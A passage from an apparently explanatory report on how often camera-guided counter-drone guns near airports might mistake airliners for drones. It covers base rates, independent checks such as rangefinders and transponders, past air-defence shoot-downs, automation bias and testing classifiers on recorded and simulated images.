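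It is good enough only if the 50% is right. If the true chance is 5%, the odds drop to 1.4 to 1 and the gun should not fire. In Denmark, the authorities were too confident at first. Thomassen acknowledged in June that the police had not been clear enough about their reservations, according to EFE. A warning based on sightings like those in Denmark should raise the odds much less than one based on, say, an intercepted message from the attacker.

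### When the flights come back

In a war, the base rate can make a mediocre classifier look excellent. Suppose 1,000 attack drones a year fly past a gun in airspace closed to airliners. Even if the classifier would label one airliner in 1,000 as a drone, the gun's crew sees hundreds of correct labels and none of these errors, because no airliners fly past. The crew may reasonably come to trust the classifier.

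Then the fighting dies down and flights resume. The classifier is the same throughout the table, with a 95% detection rate and one error per 1,000 airliner passes.

| Situation | Attack drones per year | Airliner passes per year | Airliners labelled drone per year | Odds of a drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed airspace | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | No airliners to confuse |
| First flights, some attacks | 50 | 7,300 | 7.3 | 6.5 to 1 |
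| Normal traffic | 2 | 292,000 | 292 | 1 to 154 |

The middle row may be the most dangerous in practice. With 20 airliners a day and about one attack a week, 87% of the "drone" labels are right, so the crew has little reason to distrust the system. But it labels an airliner "drone" once every seven weeks. At that rate, firing is justified only if shooting down a real drone saves more than 23 lives on average.

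Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, had a milder version of this problem in Iraq in 2003. It identifies targets by radar, so the case is relevant to base rates rather than to image recognition. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. In two incidents, Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, after the system classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles.

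The task force thought Patriot's way of operating was a poor match for the conditions it faced. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, the task force estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone. It recommended giving operators more control.

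The airport in the example has 146,000 airliner passes for every hostile drone, which is about 32 times worse than Patriot's ratio.

High percentages can conceal this. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* quotes an officer named Green, who had led a Patriot task force in Israel. He said that aircraft had flown more than 15,800 sorties by mid-April 2003, and that even if Patriot was to blame for both shoot-downs, that meant "99.8 percent success". Two errors in 15,800 sorties is actually a success rate of 99.99%. At the same error rate, a system at the airport would fire on 37 airliners a year.

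Approval for a wartime system should therefore specify the assumed air traffic and lapse when the airspace reopens. Similarly, Forsvarskommandoen considers the situation in Ukraine, where hundreds of explosive drones attack every day, so different from Denmark's in 2025 that only a limited part of Ukraine's experience applies to Denmark.

An airport can also make a "drone" label more likely to be correct by reducing the number of airliners overhead. If controllers stop departures and divert arrivals, that number falls from 33 an hour towards zero. Aircraft short of fuel may still have to land, though, so the gun must not fire until the airspace is clear.

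### The limit that civil aviation uses

European and American civil aviation guidance already says that each aircraft system failure that would destroy an airliner should be "extremely improbable", meaning about one per billion flight hours or rarer. Regulators reached this figure through a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused around a tenth of them, so regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

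Applying this to a gun on the ground requires converting hours into passes, and the choice of method matters a great deal:

- Count the whole flight. If it lasts two hours and passes one gun, the allowance is two errors per billion passes, or one at the example airport every 1,700 years.
- Count only the time in the gun's view. If that is one minute, the allowance is 1.7 errors per 100 billion passes, or one every 205,000 years.

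The 1,000-year target of 3.4 per billion is slightly looser than the result for a whole flight. No rule requires a counter-drone gun to meet either number, because the guidance covers an aircraft's own systems. The comparison is still reasonable, because passengers have no reason to accept more risk from a gun beside the runway than from a fault in the aircraft's controls. The limit would apply to the whole chain of events leading to a shot, so the classifier would not have to meet it alone if independent checks could stop the shot.

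A serious objection to borrowing the aviation limit is that it considers only airline passengers and ignores the people a drone may kill if it isn't shot down, whose deaths matter just as much. If a regulator rejects an unsafe aircraft design, passengers fly in another aircraft. But a drone may get through if the regulator rejects a counter-drone gun or insists on such a high threshold that the gun rarely fires.

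To test the objection, suppose a system at the airport makes one error per 10 million passes and detects 95% of drones. Raising its threshold cuts the error rate to 3.4 per billion but also cuts detection to 59%, the figure for the highest threshold in the earlier invented example. Each year, the stricter setting prevents 0.028 wrong shots, which saves about 4.2 lives, but misses 0.72 more drones. The stricter setting is clearly better if each of those drones would have killed one person on average, but it leads to more deaths than it prevents if each would have killed more than about six.

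So requiring near-perfect accuracy is right at an airport where most of the drones are carrying cameras, but can be a mistake in a city under attack. The break-even figure of six also assumes that the only alternative to shooting is to do nothing. If the airport can close the runway and get people under cover when it detects a possible drone, fewer people die when the system doesn't fire, which weakens the case for the looser setting.

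## Adding independent checks: distance, transponders, flight data and people

A classifier that labels one airliner pass in 1,000 as a drone would do so 292 times a year at the example airport, so other checks have to stop nearly all of the resulting shots. Distance sensors, radio signals from the aircraft, air traffic controllers, limits on where the gun may point and a human operator can each stop some of them. How many they stop together depends mostly on whether they fail on the same occasions.

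### Measuring the distance

A laser rangefinder sends a pulse of light and times the echo. The distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 10 km takes 67 microseconds and one from 100 metres takes 0.67 microseconds. Multiplying the distance by the object's apparent size gives its width, and the software can block firing at anything too wide to be a drone. A 10% error in the distance hardly matters, because a 35.8-metre-wide airliner would still measure at least 32 metres.

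This is the best check for telling a small, nearby drone from a distant airliner, whichever one the classifier mistook for the other. The distance is useful even without the width, since there is no reason to fire a gun with a 2 km range at something 10 km away.

It can still go wrong in a few ways:

- The pulse may bounce off drizzle or a bird in front of an airliner. If the echo comes from 100 metres, a 12-pixel airliner appears to be 35 centimetres wide, which seems to confirm the wrong label. Requiring several consistent echoes over a second or so should remove most of these errors.
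- The narrow beam may miss a small drone and hit the cloud behind it. The drone then seems enormous and gets through.
- Seen head-on through haze, an airliner's wings can fade from the image and leave only the body, about 4 metres wide. A cautious width limit therefore has to be below 4 metres, which also spares the larger attack drones.

Radar times an echo in the same way and works much better in fog. The strength of the echo is as ambiguous as apparent size because it falls with the fourth power of distance. An airliner that reflects 10,000 times as strongly as a drone returns an equally strong echo from ten times as far away. Radar can resolve this ambiguity because it also measures the distance.

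Radar is weaker at measuring direction. A beam 2 degrees wide is about 350 metres across at 10 km, so the system may attach a nearby drone's echo to the camera's track of an airliner behind it. A jammer can also hide the echoes in noise or send back false ones.

### Radar motion signatures

Radar can also pick up moving parts. An object moving towards the radar raises the frequency of the echo by

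frequency shift = 2 × speed / wavelength

When a drone approaches a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength at 10 m/s, the echo's frequency shifts by about 670 hertz. The drone's rotor tips, moving at perhaps 100 m/s, spread part of the echo as far as 6,700 hertz to either side. Engineers call this pattern a micro-Doppler signature, and it is a good way to tell a quadcopter from a bird.

The radar flicker from spinning blades is less reliable for telling drones from airliners. A Dash 8 airliner also has propellers, a jet engine's fan can produce a similar flicker when the radar beam enters the intake, and a jet-powered drone has no propeller to detect. The rate of the flicker helps a little. A two-bladed rotor turning 100 times a second gives 200 flashes a second, while a six-bladed airliner propeller turning 17 times a second gives about 100. But blade echoes are weak, and they fade at distances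 where the radar can still track the aircraft. A designer should treat the flicker as supporting evidence, not as sufficient grounds for firing.

### What the aircraft transmits

Most airliners broadcast their identity, altitude and position by radio using ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), with the position updated about twice a second. A receiver beside the gun compares the reported position with the direction the camera is pointing. If they match, the system holds fire regardless of the classifier's score.

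The comparison needs some tolerance. An airliner crossing 2 km away at 70 m/s moves 140 metres in two seconds, so a position report that is two seconds old places it about 4 degrees behind where it is. Software can correct for this using the reported speed.

ADS-B catches only airliners misidentified as drones, and it relies on the position the aircraft reports, which usually comes from GPS. Jamming GPS can remove the position from the broadcast, and spoofing (sending false GPS signals) can make an airliner report a position kilometres from its true one. The broadcast also has no encryption or signature, so an attacker with modest equipment can make a drone broadcast as an airliner. Several ground receivers can test such a broadcast by comparing when the signal reached each of them, since a radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond.

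Some aircraft transmit nothing, including many military aircraft, some light aircraft and any airliner with a broken transponder. Suppose the receiver normally picks up 999 airliners in 1,000, while 99% of hostile drones are silent. Silence is then 990 times as likely from a drone as from an airliner, so under those conditions it is strong evidence of a drone. If GPS jamming blocks half the airliners' reports, silence is only about twice as likely from a drone. Silence is therefore weakest as evidence on nights when people jam GPS because they expect drones.

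In IFF (identification friend or foe), a ground station sends a coded radio question instead of waiting for a broadcast, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code and, if asked, an altitude. Military versions encrypt the exchange. The station times the reply to find the distance and gets the direction from its antenna, so it can locate the aircraft even when GPS isn't working. For that reason alone, a gun near an airport should have this equipment.

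A valid encrypted reply almost proves that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves very little because the transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code. An operator can also attach a reply to the wrong aircraft.

ADS-B and IFF may also share hardware. The preliminary report by Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport (2025) on Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which air-defence fire brought down in 2024, has a single equipment entry for the transponder that replies to radar interrogations and transmits ADS-B. If that unit fails, both checks are lost.

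### Controllers, no-fire zones and height limits

Air traffic controllers know which flights to expect and can usually see them on radar. A data link can send this information to the gun, where it can be used to catch an airliner misidentified as a drone, even if the airliner's ADS-B has failed. This check is weakest in unusual situations, because a delayed or diverted flight no longer matches its plan and phoning the controllers takes longer than most engagements.

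A no-fire zone doesn't depend on identifying aircraft, because the software prevents the gun from pointing at certain parts of the sky. The zone has to cover the whole line of fire, since a heavy machine-gun bullet that misses a drone at 1 km can fly several kilometres further.

Height limits are less useful near a runway, where airliners also fly low. Airliners normally descend at about 3 degrees, which puts them 105 metres up when they are 2 km from touchdown. A gun that may fire only below 150 metres could still hit an airliner in the last 2.9 km of its approach. An attacker who learns where the zones are can fly a drone down the same approach path.

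### When two checks are hardly better than one

If a classifier and a separate check each fail once in 1,000 airliner passes, and the failures have nothing to do with each other, they fail together once in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 10% of each one's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Write p for the failure rate of each and s for the shared fraction. Then

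joint failure rate = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

The first term is 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The second is less than one in a million, so it barely matters. At the example airport, the number of airliners that get past both checks rises from 0.29 to 29 a year.

If each check fails one time in a thousand, adding a third makes it a thousand times less likely that all of them fail at once, but only if the third doesn't fail for the same reasons as the other two.

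| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks fail together | Three checks fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The third column covers the case where the common cause makes all three checks fail. A supplier would then barely reduce the joint failure rate by adding another check, but would cut it about tenfold by removing nine-tenths of the common causes.

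The common cause doesn't have to disable a check completely. Suppose two checks work perfectly except in fog, which covers 1% of passes, and each fails on one foggy pass in ten. Each check then fails on one pass in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures within the fog are unrelated, both fail on one foggy pass in 100, or one pass in 10,000 overall. Multiplying their average failure rates would wrongly give one in a million.

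A reviewer can look for common causes by taking one fault at a time and asking which checks it would weaken.

| Fault | Checks it can weaken together |
|---|---|
| Fog | Camera, laser, a person watching the video |
| GPS jamming | ADS-B, the gun's own position and clock |
| Broken aircraft transponder | ADS-B, IFF, the label on the controller's radar |
| Lost data link | Controllers' picture, airspace closures, approval from headquarters |
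| Gun's compass direction set wrongly | ADS-B matching, no-fire zones, bearings passed to controllers |

The last fault is easy to overlook because the gun still tracks and hits targets in the camera's view. Every comparison with a map is wrong, however. Pointing the camera at a mast whose position is known would reveal the fault in seconds.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's radar had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, and that the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code.

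One operator had read a military IFF reply. It probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to that distance as the airliner flew away. The flight had also taken off 27 minutes late, so the timetable was a poor guide to identifying it. The ship sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and it lacked the equipment to listen to the civilian controllers.

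The captain had under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought stress and expectation had led the crew to distort the later readings to fit the fighter they had already reported. IFF and altitude were separate measurements, but the people interpreting and relaying them shared the belief that the aircraft was a fighter.

### The Patriot shootings

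The earlier comparison between Patriot's missile targets and the friendly aircraft overhead in 2003 explains why errors were likely, and the investigations show why they weren't caught. On 22 March, a Patriot unit mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were its target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

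The battery went into action without reliable IFF or a reliable link to headquarters, which would normally have been two separate chances to save the Tornado. According to Brookings, the IFF exchange failed either in the Tornado's transponder or in the battery's ability to receive the reply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through another battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

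In the second fatal case, Patriot classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator was the remaining check, but a 2019 report by CNA, an American research centre, found that he approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators reported that the unit had not realigned its system with north after moving. The error exceeded 100 degrees, so the airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction.

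The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His orders forbade firing without approval, but he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. Its transponder was working and controllers had cleared the flight, but the operator received neither piece of information.

This account comes from the country that fired, and a Canadian government forensic team criticised it for leaving much unexplained. If the account is right, the operator broke a rule that software could have enforced by locking the launcher when the link to headquarters failed.

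### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

Flight 8243, an Embraer 190, left Baku for Grozny on 25 December 2024. According to the ministry's preliminary report, the crew told controllers at 04:26 UTC that they had lost both GPS receivers. They abandoned two attempts to land at Grozny, and for several minutes between the attempts the controller could not see the aircraft on his display. At 05:13:31, as the aircraft climbed away to return to Baku, the cockpit recorder picked up a bang, followed by a second one 25 seconds later. All three hydraulic systems failed. The crew kept the aircraft flying for more than an hour before it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

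The airspace was still open to the flight when it was damaged. Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash*, which translates parts of the report, includes calls in which a coordinator in Rostov announces a "Carpet", the Russian term for closing airspace, "at 15 minutes". That probably means 05:15, about a minute after the second bang. The transcript gives 05:21:42 for his call to Grozny, though the controllers' screens may already have shown the closure.

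Later findings have confirmed the kind of damage but not the mistake behind it:

- By December 2025 the investigators had concluded that metal fragments resembling parts of a warhead probably caused the damage, but they could not establish where the fragments came from, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025).
- An Azerbaijani government source went further and said that experts had identified a piece of a missile from the Pantsir-S, a Russian air-defence system, as Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025) relates.
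- Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian forces had launched missiles at Ukrainian drones and that two had exploded about 10 metres from the airliner, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin meets with Azerbaijani president* (2025). The Moscow Times (2025) reported that he also blamed a malfunction in the air-defence system.
- In March 2026 Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister said that all the expert assessments were in and that final conclusions would follow in the coming months, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026).

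In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan jointly attributed the crash to an unintentional air-defence strike. According to Caucasian Knot, Kazakhstan's transport ministry said afterwards that its investigation was continuing.

These findings do not establish what the missile crew saw or how long they had. If the crew mistook the airliner for a drone, a transponder reply might have stopped them. If the missiles were meant for drones and exploded beside the airliner, as Putin's account suggests, better identification would not have helped, and only closing the airspace earlier would have.

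The loss of GPS matters either way, because it apparently disabled one of the checks that protect airliners from air defences. Public trackers lost the flight's ADS-B signal at around the same time, probably because somebody was jamming GPS to stop drones.

As far as the official findings show, none of the four cases was an image-classifier error. They are still relevant to a camera-guided gun because the classifier's label would reach a crew through the same radios, displays and rules. The gun's crew would also have less time, perhaps the 18 seconds a fast drone takes to cross the Kyiv turret's range. Even the crew that shot down Flight 752 had most of a minute.

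### Whether a person catches the machine's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Researchers have measured it by giving people an automated aid and making the aid fail.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

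Experience does not prevent this. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed that the engine was normal. All of them shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered a supporting sign of fire that had not been there.

A medical experiment is closer to the task of approving an image label. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

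None of the people in these experiments were gun crews, and an operator who knows that a mistake could kill 150 people may check more carefully. But errors were fairly common in the experiments, and an operator who sees only one wrong label in several months has more reason to stop checking. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the Patriot shootings, wrote that "Humans are very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of such work, as quoted by Brookings.

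If an operator approved 65% of wrong "drone" labels, the number at the airport would fall only from 292 a year to 190. A designer who assumed that human approval fails once in 1,000 times would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 650.

An operator's approval is also less independent than it seems if the operator sees only the image the classifier used. A 12-pixel blur is ambiguous to a person too, and a box around it marked "drone" biases the operator toward that answer. The screen should show the object's measured distance and width, and any aircraft transmitting nearby. It would probably also help to ask for the operator's own identification before showing the label.

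The US Army kept Patriot's automation but changed how crews use it. Brookings reports that crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which the system still detects and tracks targets but a person decides whether to fire. Engagements of ballistic and anti-radiation missiles are typically still automatic. The change helps when the system correctly labels an aircraft, but it would not by itself have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the system had labelled both as missiles.

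### People misidentify aircraft too

Removing automation would not necessarily make a system safer. On the Vincennes, the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right.

People also have a poor record of identifying aircraft by sight. In July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 of 144 American transport aircraft carrying paratroopers, although commanders had warned them that the aircraft were coming. In April 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in daylight, identified them as Soviet-built Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people. IFF also failed, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for the area. At Borris, several soldiers who watched the same object may have fired at an airliner's lights.

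These are notorious failures, so they can't give an error rate. Controlled tests can, but not for aircraft at a distance. In the rotated-object test by Ollikka and colleagues, people's error rate was about 30% after a brief glimpse but only about 1% with unlimited time. So a trained observer with binoculars may be a very good check if they have a minute to look, but a bad one if they have only two seconds.

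### When the checks disagree

Disagreements between checks should not be settled by majority vote. The camera, the operator and the radar signature might all indicate a drone while a transponder reply from the same place indicates an airliner. The camera and the operator may be relying on the same blurred picture, and the radar signature may come from an airliner's propeller. Of the four, only the transponder reply would be unlikely to come from an ordinary drone.

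A safer rule needs positive evidence for firing and lets a single credible objection stop the shot:

- The system may fire only if it has measured the target's distance and the resulting width is too small for an airliner.
- A transponder reply or ADS-B report that matches the target's direction and distance blocks the shot, whatever the classifier's score.
- A missing answer is never evidence of a drone. If GPS jamming has removed ADS-B, the system needs a working IFF interrogator or a live picture from controllers before it may fire.
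- If the link to the controllers fails, the weapon locks unless the authority in charge of the airspace has already confirmed that no civilian aircraft are in it.
- The operator can stop any shot but can't override a block alone.

An attacker could exploit the second condition by fitting a drone with a false ADS-B transmitter. If the laser and radar both show that an object transmitting as an A320 is 800 metres away and 2 metres wide, its ADS-B identity is false. The system can then refer the block to a second person with access to the controllers' picture, who may lift it.

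The cost of this rule is that more drones get through. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of drones and four checks each wrongly block 2% of the shots at them, independently. The share of drones the gun can fire on falls to

0.95 × 0.98⁴ = 0.876

At the airport, with two hostile drones a year, the checks let through about one extra drone every seven years. Beside a city that faces 1,000 attack drones a year, they let through about 74 extra each year. If the airspace there is closed and empty, letting those 74 through protects no one, so an authority could reasonably relax the transponder conditions until flights resume.

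A drone also gets closer while the checks are made. At 400 km/h, it covers 667 metres in six seconds, a third of the turret's range. Distance measurement, ADS-B and IFF checks can all run continuously from the moment of detection, so the delay comes mainly from the person's check.

Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report, suggests that an autonomous system can use "tactical patience" or move closer to find out whether a threat is real, according to Brookings. This shifts more of the risk to the machine. A fixed gun can't move closer, but it can hold fire while its sensors gather more evidence. Waiting is easier to justify when the drone is heading for an unmanned gun, where a mistake would lose a machine, than when the gun is guarding a hospital and the people inside bear the risk.

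## Testing on recorded and simulated images

The airport calculations assumed an error rate for the classifier. Measuring that rate requires images of airliners and drones whose identity is known, in the conditions where the system will operate. Recordings of ordinary air traffic and simulated images supply most of these, and testers can use them to run the whole decision rule without aiming a weapon at anyone.

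### Building the test grid

The tester starts by listing the operating conditions at the site and dividing each into a few ranges, before seeing any results. For airliners the list might look like this:

| Condition | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Pixels on target | Under 8, 8–16, 16–32, over 32 |
| Angle | Head-on, from the side, from below |
| Light | Day, dusk or dawn, night |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain or fog |
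| Aircraft type | Large jet, small jet, turboprop |

Each cell combines one range from each row, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 cells. For example, one cell holds images of turboprops 8 to 16 pixels wide, seen head-on at dusk in haze. A second grid for drones should use the same pixel ranges so the tester can compare the two classes at equal size.

Next, the tester sets aside whole sites and whole days that the supplier may not train on. Keeping each video entirely in either the training set or the test set prevents the worst leakage, but two videos from the same afternoon still share the same sun, cloud and dirt on the lens. A site absent from the training data also better represents the buyer's site.

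Each cell of the grid then shows an error rate and the number of passes. Raghavan and colleagues recommend similar reporting for AVID, their bird and drone benchmark, and their results show how an average can hide differences between conditions. Under the most severe level of seven kinds of simulated image damage, the overlap between birds and drones rose by an average of 0.132 for the ordinary camera and 0.052 for infrared. But the overlap reached 0.222 for the ordinary camera and 0.215 for infrared under motion blur, and 0.224 for both under camera shake. A buyer who relied on the average would therefore overestimate the advantage of infrared for a camera on a swaying mast.

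*An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera* (Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well software detects aircraft, though not how well it classifies them. The test used three camera sites near Las Vegas that belong to the Galileo Project, a search for unexplained objects in the sky. The researchers sorted a week of aircraft passes into a grid by wingspan and distance, calculated the share the software detected in each cell, and left cells with fewer than ten passes blank. The software detected half the aircraft at an apparent wingspan of 1.8 pixels and missed few above 2 pixels. Without passes near the horizon, the halfway point fell to 1.5 pixels, so a tester with a similar camera should probably also sort passes by height above the horizon.

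### Labelling recordings from ADS-B

A camera with an ADS-B receiver beside it can collect labelled airliner passes all day without anyone arranging a flight. Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *TartanAviation*, did this at a regional airport near Pittsburgh:

1. When the receiver picked up an aircraft within 8 km, the cameras started recording.
2. Software filled in the aircraft's position between ADS-B reports, to get one position per video frame, and calculated the pixel where the aircraft should appear.
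3. A detector drew boxes around possible aircraft, and the software discarded any box more than 100 pixels from the calculated position.
4. People checked the video frame by frame, corrected the boxes and added visible aircraft that the detector had missed.
5. Software looked up the registration number in the American aircraft register to find the type.

Each label also includes the aircraft's distance. Domine, Biswas and colleagues, who ran an earlier Galileo Project site in Massachusetts, also attached hourly weather data to every position report (*Commissioning an All-Sky Infrared Camera Array for Detection of Airborne Objects*, 2025). Software can use the type, distance and weather to put most passes into the right cell.

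The labels are good, but errors in timing and camera direction can misplace them. Loeb and colleagues cite timing errors of −0.2 to +0.4 seconds in ADS-B reports. In the earlier example, an airliner 10 km away crosses the picture at 69 pixels per second, so a 0.4-second error puts the label 28 pixels from an aircraft only 12 pixels wide. For a typical camera at the Las Vegas sites, the error from camera direction was about 56 metres at a distance of 12 km. A bird at the label's position can therefore be labelled as an airliner.

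Some labeling mistakes show up when two cameras watch the same object. Loeb and colleagues paired tracks from two sites and matched both to a known object in 5,977 cases. The two labels disagreed in 204 of them (3.4%), so either a label or the pairing was wrong. Label errors at anything near that rate would far outnumber the errors of a classifier with an error rate of one in a million, so a person has to check every pass in which the system appears to have called an airliner a drone. This is manageable because a system worth approving will produce few such passes.

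ADS-B also labels aircraft that nobody could see. When Domine and colleagues labelled video by hand, their detector found 62.7% of the marked objects. When they used ADS-B positions instead, it found recorded aircraft in only 36% of frames. The two sets contain different objects, but part of the drop is probably due to aircraft behind cloud or too faint for a person to mark. ADS-B labels therefore give a more realistic measure of detection. However, they can understate how often airliners are mistaken for drones, because an airliner that the camera never detects can't be misclassified. To measure that error, testers should count only passes in which the system detected an object and classified it.

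### What ordinary traffic leaves out

Hostile drones don't broadcast ADS-B, and testers can't arrange for one to fly an attack path past the camera. Someone has to fly drones for the test and keep flight logs, which take the place of the ADS-B data used for airliners. In *A2A-UAV* (2026), a collection of drone images taken from the air, the logs identified each drone and people drew every bounding box by hand.

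Recorded traffic also fills the grid very unevenly. Patrikar and colleagues recorded for more than a year to cover every season, but only between sunrise and sunset, so every night cell is empty. Single-engine aircraft account for 56% of the images, and only 12.4% of the images were taken when visibility was below ten miles. At a large airport, most aircraft would be airliners, but they would follow the same few approach paths and so appear at the same few angles. An aircraft type that visits twice a year would have almost no images in its cells.

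The most serious gap is aircraft that don't transmit, because a camera that starts recording when it gets an ADS-B signal will never film them. In a single week, the receiver near Las Vegas logged 610 aircraft that did not broadcast their own position and were known only because ground stations had located them and sent out the details. They made up about a tenth of all the aircraft on record for that week. An ADS-B check on the gun can't protect these aircraft, so the classifier matters most for them. Recording continuously and identifying the silent aircraft from radar data or by hand would close the gap.

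### Rendering and generating the missing images

An engineer can use a 3D model to create images for some of the conditions missing from the recordings. Rendering software draws the model at a chosen distance and angle from a virtual camera with the real camera's focal length. Turning an airliner in steps of 10 degrees gives 36 headings, and tilting it from 30 degrees nose-down to 30 degrees nose-up in the same steps gives 7 positions for each. At ten distances, that makes 2,520 images of one aircraft type in one kind of light. The engineer must then add the haze, blur and sensor noise found in real images, because a 12-pixel aircraft is much easier to identify in a clean image.

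The newer method generates the images with a world model, a network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change. Liu and colleagues used one to build WorldUAV (November 2026), which inserts artificial drones into real footage. A language model that can interpret video selects a patch of each clip where a drone could plausibly fly and plans the drone's path through up to 125 frames. The world model paints the drone along that path, copying its appearance from a reference photograph, and the software pastes the patch back into the clip. The real background, light and weather stay unchanged. Each image takes about 15 seconds to make and costs $0.0005 in language-model fees, not counting the team's own computing.

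The result is 205,778 images, none of which is any use for measuring the airliner-as-drone error, because WorldUAV has no airliner class. The same method could presumably insert airliners, but two features of the process would need changing first:

- The language model rejects a clip unless the drone is recognisable in more than 75% of the frames it inspects. A separate detector then keeps only the frames in which it finds the drone in about the right place. Both steps remove the ambiguous images that a safety test most needs.
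- The drones are large. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the average drone in the training images would fill a square about 108 pixels wide.

Domine and colleagues trained one detector on rendered images alone and another on a mixture that included real images. They used a similar filter to label the real images, keeping only the first detector's most confident results. On hand-labelled video, the first detector found 62.7% of the objects and the second found 6.6%. One likely reason is that the second detector was trained to treat any object the first had missed as empty sky.

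### Whether simulated results hold for real images

Most of the evidence is about training on simulated images rather than testing on them. Liu and colleagues trained the same detector on different image collections and measured its average precision on three sets of real images. The simulated images come from SynDroneVision, which was made with a game engine, and the real ones come from DUT Anti-UAV.

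| Training images | Tested on DUT Anti-UAV | Tested on UAV-Eagle | Tested on Drone Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.937 | 0.773 | 0.493 |
| Rendered | 0.736 | 0.785 | 0.428 |
| WorldUAV | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.468 |
| WorldUAV and real | 0.957 | 0.837 | 0.523 |

In the first column, training on real images gives much better results than training on WorldUAV, despite using only 5,200 images against more than 190,000. However, the test images in that column come from the same collection as the real training images. On the other two test sets, which were new to every version of the detector, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Much of the apparent difference between simulated and real images may therefore be the ordinary difference between one image source and another. Training on a mix of both kinds worked best on all three test sets.

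A system's score on simulated images may not predict its score on real ones. In the Massachusetts figures from Domine and colleagues, recall, the share of objects detected, was 90% on rendered video but 62.7% on hand-labelled real video. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different objects and scoring rules, and the rendered skies were plain.

ADS-B recordings allow a better comparison. They provide each aircraft's type, position and heading, so an engineer can render every recorded pass and compare the classifier's scores on the real and rendered images. Suppose the classifier mistakes 8% of real airliners in the hazy, head-on cells for drones, but only 2% of the rendered ones. The simulator then understates the error rate in those cells by a factor of four and is unsuitable for testing them. If the real and simulated rates agree in the cells on either side of an empty one,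 that is some reason to believe the simulated result for the empty cell too.

Even a crude simulator is useful for finding failures. If a rendered turboprop gets a drone score of 0.95 from one angle, the tester knows to look for real recordings of turboprops from that angle. A million correct results on rendered images are much weaker evidence, because the images all share the simulator's errors.

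### Measuring calibration

To check whether the scores are calibrated, the tester groups the passes by drone score and counts how many in each group really were drones. In this invented test there are 313 drones and 687 airliners:

| Drone score | Passes | Average score | Drones | Share that were drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 500 | 0.06 | 20 | 4% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 36 | 45% |
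| 0.6–0.8 | 120 | 0.71 | 72 | 60% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 200 | 0.94 | 160 | 80% |

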